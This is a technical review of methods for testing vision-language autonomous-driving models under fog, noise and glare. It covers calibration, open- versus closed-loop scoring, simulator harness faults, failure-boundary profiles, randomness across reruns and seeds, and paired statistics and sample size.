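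Both plans count as unsafe under the threshold, so a growing share above 5 metres could still reflect mild caution. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe deviations above 5 metres as "sufficient for multi-lane departure at highway speeds", but that would be true only if the 5 metres were a sideways shift rather than a norm. In trials where the explanation changed, the mean deviation was much larger, at 21.8 metres. If the gap between the plans grew steadily, it would reach 4.7 metres at the end, and the car would leave its lane if most of that gap was sideways.

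The norm also grows with the number of waypoints. If Alpamayo 1 returned a waypoint every half second instead of every tenth, the same two paths would have a deviation of about 2.2 metres instead of 5. Testers can avoid this by reporting the mean distance per waypoint, with lengthwise and sideways distances listed separately, as Cercola and colleagues did.

### Does confidence fall with accuracy?

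Two models can lose the same amount of accuracy but differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose both answer 80% of questions correctly on clean images and 50% in fog. If one model's average confidence falls from 80% to 55%, the car can slow down or hand over control when confidence is low. If the other's stays at 80%, the car can't use confidence to detect that the answers have become less reliable.

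A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured ECE for five models under glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens. On NuScenes-QA-mini, a set of questions about recorded street scenes, glare lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5% and raised its ECE from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident in every group, its mean confidence was accuracy plus ECE, so it rose slightly, from 91.6% on clean images to 92.9% with glare, while the number of correct answers fell by almost a third.

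On the same assumption, Alpamayo 1.5's confidence fell slightly, from 69.1% to 67.0%, while its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.1%.

ECE doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is 50% confident in every answer and right half the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Mammen and colleagues therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance level. They calculated it from a separate confidence rating that accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer.

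With glare, DriveFusionQA-4B's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 36.4% and its ECE improved from 23.8 to 22.0 points, but its AUROC fell from 61.6% to 54.9%. A tester who looked only at the drop in accuracy would have concluded that glare did no harm.

Accuracy scoring can also penalise a model for answering that it can't tell what an image shows. In DriveBench, several models became less accurate when the question mentioned the damage to the image, partly because they began to answer that they could not determine what an object was doing. According to *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, they rarely gave such answers unprompted. Testers should therefore count these answers separately from wrong ones.

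These calibration results are for answers to questions, not planned paths. If a model samples several paths, a tester could check whether they spread further apart in the scenarios where fog makes the plan worse.

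## Scoring one plan or a whole drive

A tester can score a single plan a model makes in fog, or let the model drive through the fog and score the whole trip. The two tests can rank the same models differently, and a small drop in score on one doesn't guarantee a small drop on the other.

### The case for scoring one plan

In an open-loop test, every model gets the same input. If the tester adds fog to one recorded moment and fixes the random seed, any change in the plan is due to the fog. In a closed-loop test, this holds only until the car first deviates from its fog-free run. If the fog makes it brake a second earlier, it may never encounter the pedestrian who made the scenario difficult.

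Open-loop tests can also use real camera images, whereas a closed-loop simulator has to generate its own. The trials don't depend on each other, so a tester can run thousands in parallel. The scoring needn't add randomness. In *NAVSIM*, a model that always returns the same plan gets the same score on every run.

### The case for scoring a whole drive

A single plan that starts on the recorded path doesn't show whether the model would correct its small errors during a drive or let them grow. Suppose a model replans every half second. Each plan takes the car b metres too far to the left but also removes a share c of the offset that the car already has:

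new offset = (1 − c) × old offset + b

The offset settles at b/c. If b is 0.1 metres and c is 0.2, the car ends up half a metre off centre. If fog lowers c to 0.05 and leaves b unchanged, the offset grows towards 2 metres. After ten plans, or 5 seconds, it passes 0.8 metres, enough to take a typical car over the lane line. An open-loop test would find no effect from the fog, because every plan starts on the recorded path, where the old offset is zero and only b matters.

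Other road users can also react in closed loop. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lane change that narrowly cuts in front of another car. The manoeuvre may look safe in a replayed recording, where the other car continues as before, but in a reactive simulator that car may brake or swerve and cause a new conflict. Timing faults, such as the delays in *Bench2Drive-Robust*, also have their full effect only when the car is moving.

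### Tests between the two

NAVSIM's four-second simulation can detect that a plan leads to a collision, but the model cannot correct the plan during the simulation. *NAVSIM* compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for 151 planners. PDMS agreed with closed-loop scores better than a displacement-based score did, and the agreement improved when closed-loop runs lasted 4 seconds instead of 15.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage, which became NAVSIM v2. It uses the synthetic views in NavHard, the difficult NAVSIM test. Cao and colleagues rendered these in advance, from positions up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver ended up and at 5-metre intervals along the road. The model first plans from the recorded images, then plans again from each rendered view. The views closest to the end of its first plan count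 most:

weight of a view = exp(−d²/0.2)

Here d is the distance between the end of the first plan and the position of the view. If d is in metres, a view half a metre away gets 29% of the weight of a view exactly where the plan ends, and a view one metre away gets less than 1%. The final score is the score of the first plan multiplied by the weighted average of the other scores.

Across 83 planners, this two-stage score explained 80% of the variance in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single stage. It needed 13 plans per scenario on average, while the closed-loop runs needed 80. However, the closed-loop scores came from nuPlan, a simulator that gives planners the true positions of other road users instead of camera images. The 80% therefore doesn't measure how well the method predicts the driving of camera-based models, with or without fog.

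Cao and colleagues checked the rendered images with LTF, a camera-based planner, which scored 62.3 on the real images, 61.0 on rendered copies of the same views and 44.2 on the off-path views. Rendering lowered the score only slightly, so most of the loss probably comes from starting away from the path. Some of it could also come from differences in traffic, because the off-path views start four seconds later. A robustness tester could add fog to both stages and check whether the model still returns to the path, which depends on c in the example above.

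### Good plans and bad drives

Wang and colleagues collected published results for models tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. For the eight models with complete data, the rank correlation between PDMS and the driving score was 0.90. Displacement error tracked the driving score much less closely. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 for seven models, although the values in their table give −0.14. With so few models, neither of these two figures differs reliably from zero.

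Even at 0.90, some models ranked differently on the two scores. SafeDrive was third by PDMS but fifth by driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, for which CARLA deducts points, but their own data make that doubtful. SafeDrive had a higher progress score in NAVSIM (84.3) than the two models that overtook it (81.8 and 82.3). Also, the driving scores come from a version of the rules that reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it.

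*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied why models that do well in open loop can do badly in closed loop. It rebuilt 421 scenes from NavHard in a simulator that renders its own camera images. Each model drove for 8 seconds and replanned every half second. Its score was the share of the route it completed multiplied by the average of an extended PDM Score, which also covers traffic lights and lane keeping. Human drivers scored 91.14.

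The clearest case is DiffusionDriveV2, which adds reinforcement learning to an earlier model, DiffusionDrive, and uses an open-loop score as the reward. It does better than DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM but worse in BridgeSim, where it scored 29.81 against DiffusionDrive's 43.29. It also scored lower when the other cars reacted to the tested car (31.94 against 45.30) and when they deliberately created dangerous situations (28.17 against 38.68).

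Three other models appear both in BridgeSim and on the NAVSIM v2 leaderboard that Cao and colleagues published.

| Model | NAVSIM v2 | BridgeSim |
|---|---|---|
| LTF | 25.1 | 50.10 |
| RAP | 39.6 | 52.08 |
| DrivoR | 54.5 | 42.79 |

DrivoR scored more than twice as high as LTF on NAVSIM v2 but lower than LTF in BridgeSim, although both tests use NavHard scenes. One possible reason is that these models learned from real recordings, and some may handle BridgeSim's computer-generated images better than others. This also makes Alpamayo-R1's BridgeSim score of 37.78 hard to interpret.

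Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the images from the effect of driving in closed loop. They trained a network to adjust the models' internal representations for the change in images, which recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also computed open-loop scores on the rendered scenes, so that the open-loop and closed-loop tests used the same graphics. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores still fell sharply once the drive lasted longer than the four-second plan. This analysis seems to cover only five models, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

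Zhao and colleagues then raised the closed-loop scores without retraining the planners. At each step, their method picks the best of the model's candidate paths, or keeps the previous plan if no new path is better. Together with the image adjustment, this raised DiffusionDriveV2's score from 29.81 to 61.46, which suggests that the model's candidates had often included a good path when it selected a worse one. But the method also uses the road layout and the speeds of other cars, and it ranks paths by nearly the same score that BridgeSim computes. Part of the gain therefore comes from information the original model didn't have.

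### How the harness affects the score

A closed-loop score measures the model together with its harness, the software that feeds the model inputs, carries out its plan and computes the score. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller can replace the model's steering. The controller computes one steering angle towards a point about 4 metres along the model's path and another towards a target point on the prescribed route. It uses the second angle whenever that angle is smaller than the first or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, it did so in more than half of the frames.

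Aghajanzadeh and colleagues removed this behaviour and retested UniAD and VAD, two widely cited camera-based models. They also corrected the position of the target point, which the models take as input. The point was typically about 5 metres ahead in UniAD's training data, but the default harness placed it a median of 65 metres ahead. For comparison, they ran a baseline that uses no sensors and steers towards the target point at a constant 5 metres per second.

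| Model | Default harness | Model's own steering | Own steering and corrected target point |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | – | – |

The test used only ten routes, so one route can change the average by up to 10 points. UniAD's average fell by 34 points, which requires losses on at least four routes, so a single unlucky run is unlikely to explain the fall.

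The effect on the full benchmark appears to be smaller. With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.58 and VAD 46.18 on all 220 routes. Wang and colleagues list published scores of 45.81 for UniAD and 42.35 for VAD. The corrections seem to reverse the models' order, but UniAD loses about 8 points instead of 27. This fault doesn't affect six other models in *Comfortably Stuck*, because they don't use the default controller.

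In a robustness test, this kind of controller can hide a perturbation's effect on the model, because the target point doesn't depend on the cameras. If fog blinds a model and the controller keeps steering along the route, the score will drop only a little. The constant-speed baseline scored within five points of both models, and its score wouldn't drop under any camera fault.

Bench2Drive's comfort score favors cars that stand still. It divides a drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if measures such as acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits. A stationary car always passes, but a moving car almost never does, partly because the software compares values in degrees with limits in radians. Across eight models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent standing still. Fog that made a car stand still would therefore appear to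 make the ride more comfortable. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed the errors and scored comfort by distance instead of time, which lowered the correlation to 0.06.

Models that return only text need a translator to turn their answers into control values for the car. *BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model for this. When LLaVA-1.5-13B translated for the driving model DriveLM, the comfort score was 28.95 if the translator generated steering, throttle and brake values freely and 69.86 if it chose them from a fixed list. The driving score was also higher with the list (42.06 against 37.29), but the success rate was lower (5.00% against 6.82%). The car also drove more slowly relative to traffic with the list, so some of the extra comfort may again come from standing still.

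### Why pushing through can beat stopping

The driving score can reward the wrong decision even when the harness works as intended. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed two parked cars in CARLA and narrowed the gap between them in twelve steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. They tested six learned models and a rule-based expert, each three times per width. The tested car is 1.84 metres wide, and they count gaps below 2.30 metres as blocked to leave room for mirrors and a safety margin. The table covers each system's twelve runs at the four blocked widths.

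| System | Runs that stopped | Runs with contact | Mean driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 | 12 | 52.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 6 | 44.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 0 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 1 | 39.2 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 0 | 39.1 |
| Rule-based expert | 12 | 0 | 37.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 12 | 36.1 |

SimLingo, a model built on a VLM, never stopped and had the highest score. The three systems that always stopped scored between 37.8 and 40.6.

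This happens because a car that stops gives up the rest of its route. If it stops after 39% of the route, it scores at most 39. If it instead pushes through, hits one parked car and finishes the route, it scores 100 × 0.60 = 60 under CARLA's older rules and 100/1.70 = 59 under the newer ones. With a second collision, it scores 36 or 42. The ranking therefore depends on the number of collisions and on where the gap is. If the gap came after 70% of the route, stopping would score 70, which is higher than all of these scores for pushing through. Extra collisions may explain why BridgeDrive scored only 36.1 although it never stopped either.

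This can also make an improvement look like a loss of robustness. If fog made SimLingo stop at the blocked gaps, its score there would probably fall from 52 to about 39, even though its decisions had improved.

### Failure-boundary profiles

Bulat and colleagues propose a test that separates the decision from its execution. They vary one measured factor, such as the width of a gap, and estimate two probabilities at each value. Commitment is the probability that the car attempts to pass, and competence is the probability that it passes without contact. To each set of results, they fit a curve:

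P(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(x − x*)))

Here x is the gap width, β is the steepness of the curve, and x*, which they call the failure boundary, is the width at which the probability is one half. They resample the runs to get an interval for x* because reruns with the same seed can end differently.

TFv6 had a commitment boundary of 2.82 metres and a competence boundary of 2.84 metres, so it attempted roughly the gaps it could pass. HiP-AD usually attempted gaps wider than 2.19 metres but usually passed cleanly only above 2.51 metres. SimLingo attempted every gap, including the closed one, and its competence boundary was 3.38 metres.

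To summarise such results, Bulat and colleagues define decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of clean passes at passable gaps + share of stops at blocked gaps)

A car that always stops scores 0.5, and a car that never stops scores at most 0.5. The published averages combine the parked-car test with two tests of left turns across oncoming traffic. The left-turn tests vary the time between oncoming cars, and the correct decision is sometimes to wait. The expert had a decision accuracy of 0.74, TFv6 0.60 and BridgeDrive 0.26. BridgeDrive's driving score was close to TFv6's, at 71.8 against 75.5.

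The average can hide a dangerous change, so testers should report both halves. Bulat and colleagues also tested a warehouse robot before and after further training, which raised its decision accuracy from 0.34 to 0.50. In one set of aisles not used in training, the original robot stopped in all 15 trials with a blocked gap, while the retrained robot never stopped and hit something every time.

The labels also depend on a judgment about which gaps are passable. One gap labelled "blocked" is 2.07 metres wide, and PlanT 2.0 drove through it three times without touching anything. When Bulat and colleagues counted this gap as passable, the two best and two worst systems kept their ranks, but the order of the others changed.

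A robustness test could measure both boundaries on clean images and again in fog. Suppose both start at 2.8 metres and only one rises to 3.1 metres in fog. The driving score could fall whichever one rises, but a higher commitment boundary means the model has become more cautious, while a higher competence boundary means it now attempts gaps at which it usually hits something.

### Which claims each test supports

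The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on recorded drives and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic, because the two tests' scores support different claims. For a test in fog, those claims would be:

| Test | A claim that a drop can support |
|---|---|
| One plan, scored with ADE | Fog moves the plans further from the recorded path. |
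| One plan, scored with PDMS | In fog, the plans are worse over the next four seconds, provided that other road users do not react. |
| NAVSIM v2 | In fog, the model plans worse from the recorded position or recovers less well from positions nearby. |
| Closed-loop drive | In fog, the model drives worse with this harness in this simulator. |
| Failure-boundary profile | Fog changes which gaps the model attempts or which it passes cleanly. |

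A small drop in PDMS in fog doesn't show that a model still drives well there. PDMS and the driving score had a rank correlation of 0.90, but that was measured across different models on clean input. The correlation would be just as high in fog if the fog left every PDMS unchanged and halved every driving score. To find out whether open-loop drops predict closed-loop drops, a tester has to measure both for the same models under the same conditions.

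## Repeated trials and the sources of randomness

Part of any performance drop measured in fog is due to chance. A second run on the same images can produce a different explanation, path or crash. The noise floor is how much a result changes when the test is repeated with a new random seed or with no changes at all. A tester can't attribute a drop smaller than the noise floor to the fog.

Results vary for four main reasons, and each bears on a different question.

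| Source of variation | What differs between runs | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The words and the path that the model draws | Would the same model plan differently from the same images? |
| Rounding on graphics processors (GPUs) | The last digits of the model's calculations | Would another laboratory get the same result with the same model and seed? |
| Simulator | Physics and traffic | Would the same drive end the same way again? |
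| Training seed | The model's weights | Would the same training method produce an equally good model again? |

The training seed matters when a researcher claims that training with explanations makes models more robust, because a second training run might have produced a better or worse model by luck. A tester measuring how much fog harms Alpamayo 1 can ignore the seed, since everyone downloads the same weights.

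### Reruns in a simulator

Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same traffic seed, and two of the runs used exactly the same command. The five runs produced two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, where the physics engine diverged. The gap between the scores matches the penalty for one extra collision with a vehicle, which multiplies the score by 0.60 under CARLA's older rules (53.7 × 0.60 = 32.2).

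If reruns diverge only after a collision, the noise floor depends on how well the model drives. A model that never hits anything on clear images would get the same score on every rerun. In fog, it may collide on some routes, and its scores on those routes would be partly random. A noise floor measured only on clear images could therefore be too low for runs in fog.

In HUGSIM, reruns diverge starting with the first plan. Zhang and colleagues reran their planner, VLG-Drive, on 54 scenarios with the same type of GPU and on 55 with a different type. The score of a single episode, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of 12 points on the same type and 16 points across types. VLG-Drive doesn't sample words or paths, and the simulator waits for each plan, so neither sampling nor delay explains the variation.

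Zhang and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to the GPU's calculations. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can differ between runs, which can change how the result is rounded. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store all nine digits of 100,000,001. In a different order, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. In VLG-Drive, such differences moved the first plan by a few centimetres. The car then received slightly different images, which changed the next plan, and the difference grew.

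These changes largely cancelled out in the average. The mean over the rerun scenarios changed by −0.4 points on the same type of GPU and by +1.4 points on the other type. Both shifts are within the range expected from chance. If the changes are independent across scenarios, the noise in the mean over all 420 scenarios is 12/√420, or about 0.6 points. Zhang and colleagues also estimated it at under one point, although they didn't rerun the full set.

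The difference between two complete runs includes the noise of both, so its standard deviation is about 0.8 points. For a category of 20 scenarios, it would be 3.8 points. A tester who breaks a HUGSIM result down by category could easily mistake random variation between runs for an effect of fog.

NAVSIM's scoring adds no randomness, as *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes. A model such as Alpamayo 1 can still get a different score when the test is repeated if it samples a different path.

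Bulat and colleagues tested a warehouse robot in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, which repeated runs exactly in their audit. They ran the robot's policy five times at each gap, and any differences between those runs came from the policy's own sampling. They do not pool results from different simulator versions or GPU types.

Some simulators vary parts of a scenario even when the seed is fixed. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found that the driving simulator MetaDrive can re-randomise traffic at every reset, regardless of the scenario seed. They fixed the traffic and started a fresh simulator for each episode. Another simulator, Bullet Safety-Gym, had no working way to set a seed, so they ran 200 episodes per trained policy instead of the 50 they used in MetaDrive. A tester can check for hidden randomness by running a scenario twice with the test car parked and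 comparing the positions of the other vehicles.

### Training the same model again

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested MOVER, a method that gives extra weight to parts of a scene that hardly change, such as a stopped vehicle. They used it to train a planner three times with different seeds and ran each trained planner on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. The driving scores were 96.61, 95.83 and 97.12, with a standard deviation of 0.65. The average gain over a control that weighted all parts equally was 0.60 points, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 1.67. Three training runs of each version were too few to show that the method helps.

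The 0.65 also includes some of CARLA's randomness, because each trained version drove the routes only once:

variance of the scores = variance from training + variance from reruns

Driving the routes several times with one trained version would measure the second term. Without those reruns, a rough guess is still possible. One of the three versions failed on 22 routes. Suppose each of these routes could end with one of two equally likely scores, 21.5 points apart as in Bulat and colleagues' scenario. The standard deviation would then be 10.75 points for each of these routes and 10.75 × √22/220 = 0.23 points for the mean over all 220 routes. On this assumption, differences between reruns would account for about an eighth of the variance and training for the rest.

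Ang and colleagues also trained their planner, which chooses among 64 candidate paths, three times on NAVSIM, and the three versions had PDMS scores of 94.488, 94.502 and 94.492. A single sample that changes from 0 to 100 moves the mean over navtest's 12,146 samples by 0.008 points, so the versions' gains and losses cancelled almost exactly. Other planners may vary more. VLG-Drive's three versions scored between 88.21 and 88.35 on the same split, a range ten times as wide.

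NavHard gives a clearer example of the risk. VLG-Drive combines features from a VLM and a geometry model before planning, and Zhang and colleagues compared it with a version that received the two sets of features separately. The three training runs of that version scored 28.43, 30.45 and 30.01. VLG-Drive leads by 3.35 points in the main comparison, which uses the first run of each version, but by 2.03 points when three runs of each are averaged.

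Training again with the same seed doesn't necessarily produce the same model. Tetteh and Fleming trained driving policies in MetaDrive by reinforcement learning and counted catastrophic episodes, in which the safety cost exceeded four times its budget. In the hardest setting, their method lowered the rate of these episodes from 31.6% to 19.4%, a drop of 12.2 percentage points. But in that setting, two sets of policies trained separately with the same configuration differed by 8.2 points overall and by 11.5 points on the four training seeds they shared. The 95% interval for the improvement, based on ten seeds, runs from 3.2 to 21.8 points. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that they can detect the direction of the effect but can't estimate its size precisely.

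### What a fixed seed holds constant

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the seed to 42 before every clean and every perturbed run, and conclude that sampling variation does not contribute to the share of changed explanations. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable if the input stays the same and rounding doesn't interfere. But when the image changes, the same random numbers can select different words, so sampling variation can still contribute to that share.

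A VLM assigns a probability to every possible next word. In a simple version of sampling, the software divides the range from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each word and as long as that word's probability. It then draws a random number and picks the word whose segment contains it. Suppose an explanation can begin with "Keep" (probability 0.52) or "Slow" (0.48), and the random number is 0.50. On the clean image, the segment for "Keep" runs from 0 to 0.52, so the software picks "Keep". If mild noise in the image lowers the probability of "Keep" to 0.49, the same random number selects "Slow", and a change of only 3 percentage points leads the explanation to describe a different action.

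With a random number of 0.20, the explanation would still begin with "Keep" even if the noise had lowered that word's probability to 0.25. A tiny shift in the probabilities can therefore change the explanation, and a large shift can leave it unchanged.

Using the same seed still makes the comparison less noisy. In this example, the first word differs for 3% of seeds if both runs share the seed, and about half the time if they use different seeds. But the share of changed explanations depends on both the perturbation and how widely the model's probability was already spread across different explanations. Some of the clips whose explanations changed under all eight conditions in *Lost in Fog* may be clips where that probability was widely spread even without a perturbation.

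Sampling can also make the path depend on the length of the explanation. If Alpamayo 1's action expert draws its starting noise from the same stream of random numbers as the VLM, a longer explanation uses more of them, so the path starts from different noise and would move even if the explanation's content had no influence on it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a single seed and do not mention separate streams. If there was only one stream, this effect could account for part of their main finding, that plans moved 5.3 times as far when the explanation changed.

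Their test of image filters suggests that the clean and perturbed runs may have used different random numbers. With no filter, the mean deviation was 21.6 metres for noise of σ = 30, 23.7 metres for σ = 70, 21.9 metres in darkness and 21.1 metres in fog. In the main experiment, it was about 16 metres for σ = 70 and probably about 11 metres for σ = 30. The deviations in the filter test hardly depend on the perturbation, and they are close to the 21.8 metres for plans with a changed explanation. Different random numbers would produce this pattern if plans from two draws were typically more than 20 metres apart by this measure. However, a selection of unusually difficult clips could also raise the deviations.

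Resetting the seed to 42 before every run also means that all 1,996 clips start from the same random numbers. If those numbers happen to lead to slightly faster plans, they may do so in many clips at once, and averaging over the clips won't remove the effect. It is safer to give each clip its own seed and reuse that seed for all the clip's conditions.

### The missing control

A tester can measure how often sampling alone changes the explanation by running the clean images again with a different seed and counting the changes. For *Lost in Fog*, this would take 1,996 more trials and about 4.5 GPU-hours, based on the 40 GPU-hours used for the original 17,964 trials. The count could be high. Kimi-K3, for example, changed 79% of its answers on repeated images.

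The tester should not subtract this count directly from the published shares. Suppose a new seed changes 40% of the explanations on clean images. Heavy fog changed 34% in *Lost in Fog*, but that comparison used the same seed in both runs, which keeps the number of changes down. A fair comparison needs different seeds throughout:

effect of fog = C − (A + B)/2

A is the share of clips whose explanations differ between two clean runs, B is the share that differ between two foggy runs, and C is the share that differ between a clean run and a foggy one. Apart from chance variation, the result is zero if fog leaves the probability of every explanation unchanged, and positive if fog changes any of them.

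Both A and B are necessary. Suppose the model chooses between two explanations equally often on clean images but picks the first 90% of the time in fog. Two clean runs differ in 50% of cases (A), and so do a clean and a foggy run (C), so comparing only A with C would suggest that fog has no effect. Two foggy runs differ in only 18% of cases (B), so the formula gives 50 − (50 + 18)/2 = 16 percentage points. The formula also works for the average distance between plans.

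Repeating the clean images with the same seed is useful because any change in the output must come from rounding or a fault in the test harness. A tester could instead always choose the most likely word rather than sampling. But this tests the model at a setting its users may not choose, and a small change in the image can still reverse a close decision.

### Two sets of results that should match

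Priyadershi and Frtunikj report two sets of ADE values for Alpamayo 1 with explanations, one in the main results and one in their comparison of planning with and without explanations. The table gives both sets in metres, with the increase over the clean run.

| Condition | Main results | Rise | Explanation comparison | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 | – | 2.01 | – |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 | +0.01 | 2.02 | +0.01 |
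| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 | +0.07 | 1.97 | −0.04 |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 | +0.15 | 2.10 | +0.09 |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 | +0.30 | 2.23 | +0.22 |
| Darkness | 2.06 | +0.05 | 2.04 | +0.03 |
| Brightness | 2.06 | +0.06 | 2.03 | +0.02 |
| Light fog | 2.06 | +0.06 | 2.02 | +0.01 |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | +0.09 | 2.09 | +0.08 |

The two sets use the same model, clips, settings and seed, so they should be identical. But at σ = 30 they differ by 0.10 metres, which is larger than each of six of the eight increases in the main results. In the second set, the model planned better with this noise than without it.

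The paper does not explain the difference. The second set may come from a different subset of clips, since its table does not give the number of clips, but a random subset is unlikely to be the reason. Explanations improved planning with a p-value below 0.0001 in every condition, even where the standardised effect was only 0.11, which requires more than 1,100 clips. In a random subset of that size, the rise at σ = 30 would have a standard error of about 0.03 metres around the full set's value, but the observed difference is 0.11 metres. Different random numbers could also have caused the difference, especially if every clip shared them.

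The smaller rises, such as 0.06 metres for light fog, are hard to interpret until someone finds the cause. The published p-value of 0.006 for light fog doesn't resolve this, because it reflects only variation between clips within one set of runs.

### Attempts in one conversation

Repeated attempts show how much results vary by chance only if each attempt starts without memory of the others. *DrivingBench*, by Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, has general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a course marked with cones. Each model has up to three attempts in one continuous chat, with a written reflection after each, so the attempts are not independent. The score is the share of the course that the car covers while staying within 4 metres of the centreline.

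| Model | First attempt | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Claude Fable 5.1's three results have a mean of 21% and a standard deviation of about 20 points, but they aren't independent trials, because the model could draw on its first two attempts during the third. It may have learned from them or been lucky, and one conversation isn't enough to tell which. GPT-5.6 Sol's three identical scores don't prove that its driving is repeatable, because it could have copied its earlier approach from the chat.

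Each conversation is one independent trial, and the leaderboard has one conversation per model. Running several per model would separate chance from learning, because the spread of first attempts across conversations would measure chance and the average improvement from the first attempt to the third would measure learning.

Ramabadran and colleagues rank models by first attempt and by best attempt. The order is the same in both rankings, but Claude Fable 5.1 leads Grok 4.6 by 1 point on first attempts and by 34 on best attempts. The best of several attempts tends to score higher than a single attempt, even without learning between attempts.

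The same problem can arise in a test on recorded clips if the harness keeps earlier trials in the model's context. A model that has just explained a clean clip could repeat its answer when it is given the same clip with fog added, and would then appear more robust than it is. The harness should therefore clear the context before every trial.

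## Comparing conditions and models: pairing, sample size and rankings

Variation between reruns is only one source of error in a comparison. In *SUV* (2026), a planner scored a PDMS of 90.84 on navtest in all six evaluations with the same weights and seed, but it would have scored differently on a different set of 12,146 samples. A tester therefore also has to work out how much of a measured drop could come from the choice of scenarios.

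### Paired and unpaired errors

The standard error of a mean is the typical distance between the measured mean and the mean over an unlimited supply of similar scenarios. For n independent scores with a standard deviation of s, it is s/√n. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured mean.

Suppose a tester runs the clean images on one set of n scenarios and the foggy images on another. The two means vary independently, so their variances add up:

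unpaired standard error = √((s_A² + s_B²)/n)

If both conditions run on the same n scenarios, the tester can subtract the scores scenario by scenario and treat the differences as a single set of scores, with a standard deviation of s_d:

paired standard error = s_d/√n = √((s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B)/n)

Here r is the correlation between the clean and the foggy scores. A difficult junction tends to raise the error with or without fog, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared difficulty. If the two standard deviations are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of scenarios the tester needs, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth.

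In *Lost in Fog*, the ADE on clean images had a standard deviation of 1.89 metres across 1,996 clips. If it varied as much in light fog, the unpaired standard error of the difference in means is 1.89 × √(2/1,996) = 0.060 metres. Light fog raised the mean ADE by 0.06 metres, or one unpaired standard error, and chance alone produces a difference at least that large about a third of the time. But the published p-value of 0.006 corresponds to 2.75 standard errors, so the test's standard error must have been 0.06/2.75 = 0.022 metres. Only a paired test could have given such a small value, which implies a correlation of about 0.87 between a clip's ADE on clean images and its ADE in light fog.

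Pairing helps less when the perturbation is strong, because a strong perturbation also changes which clips are difficult. For the heaviest noise, the same calculation gives a paired standard error of 0.035 metres.

With paired data, two conditions can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The interval for mean ADE is 1.92 to 2.08 metres on clean images and 2.07 to 2.24 metres with noise of σ = 50, but the p-value for the difference is 4 × 10⁻⁷. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends publishing the difference itself, with its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores. Readers can't calculate the standard error or the correlation from two published averages. A paired test requires each model's results on the individual examples, as *TriDrive* (2026) notes.

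### How many scenarios a comparison needs

A difference counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of success, called 80% power, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting 2.8 × s_d/√n equal to the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, gives

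n = 7.85 × s_d²/δ²

For light fog, s_d is 0.022 × √1,996, or about 0.98 metres. Detecting a rise of 0.05 metres then requires about 2,990 clips, each run twice. Without pairing, s_d² becomes 2 × 1.89², and the test requires about 22,400 clips in each group, or 44,900 trials in total instead of 5,980.

The first of these numbers is approximate, because the published rise of 0.06 metres could be anything from 0.055 to 0.065 and the p-value is also rounded. The required number lies between about 2,450 and 3,600.

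With 1,996 clips, the smallest effect of light fog that the study could reliably detect was 2.8 × 0.022 = 0.06 metres, about the size of the observed effect. The differences under darkness varied more, with a standard error of about 0.026 metres. If darkness really raises the ADE by 0.05 metres, the study had slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. The p-value of 0.058 is therefore poor evidence that darkness does no harm.

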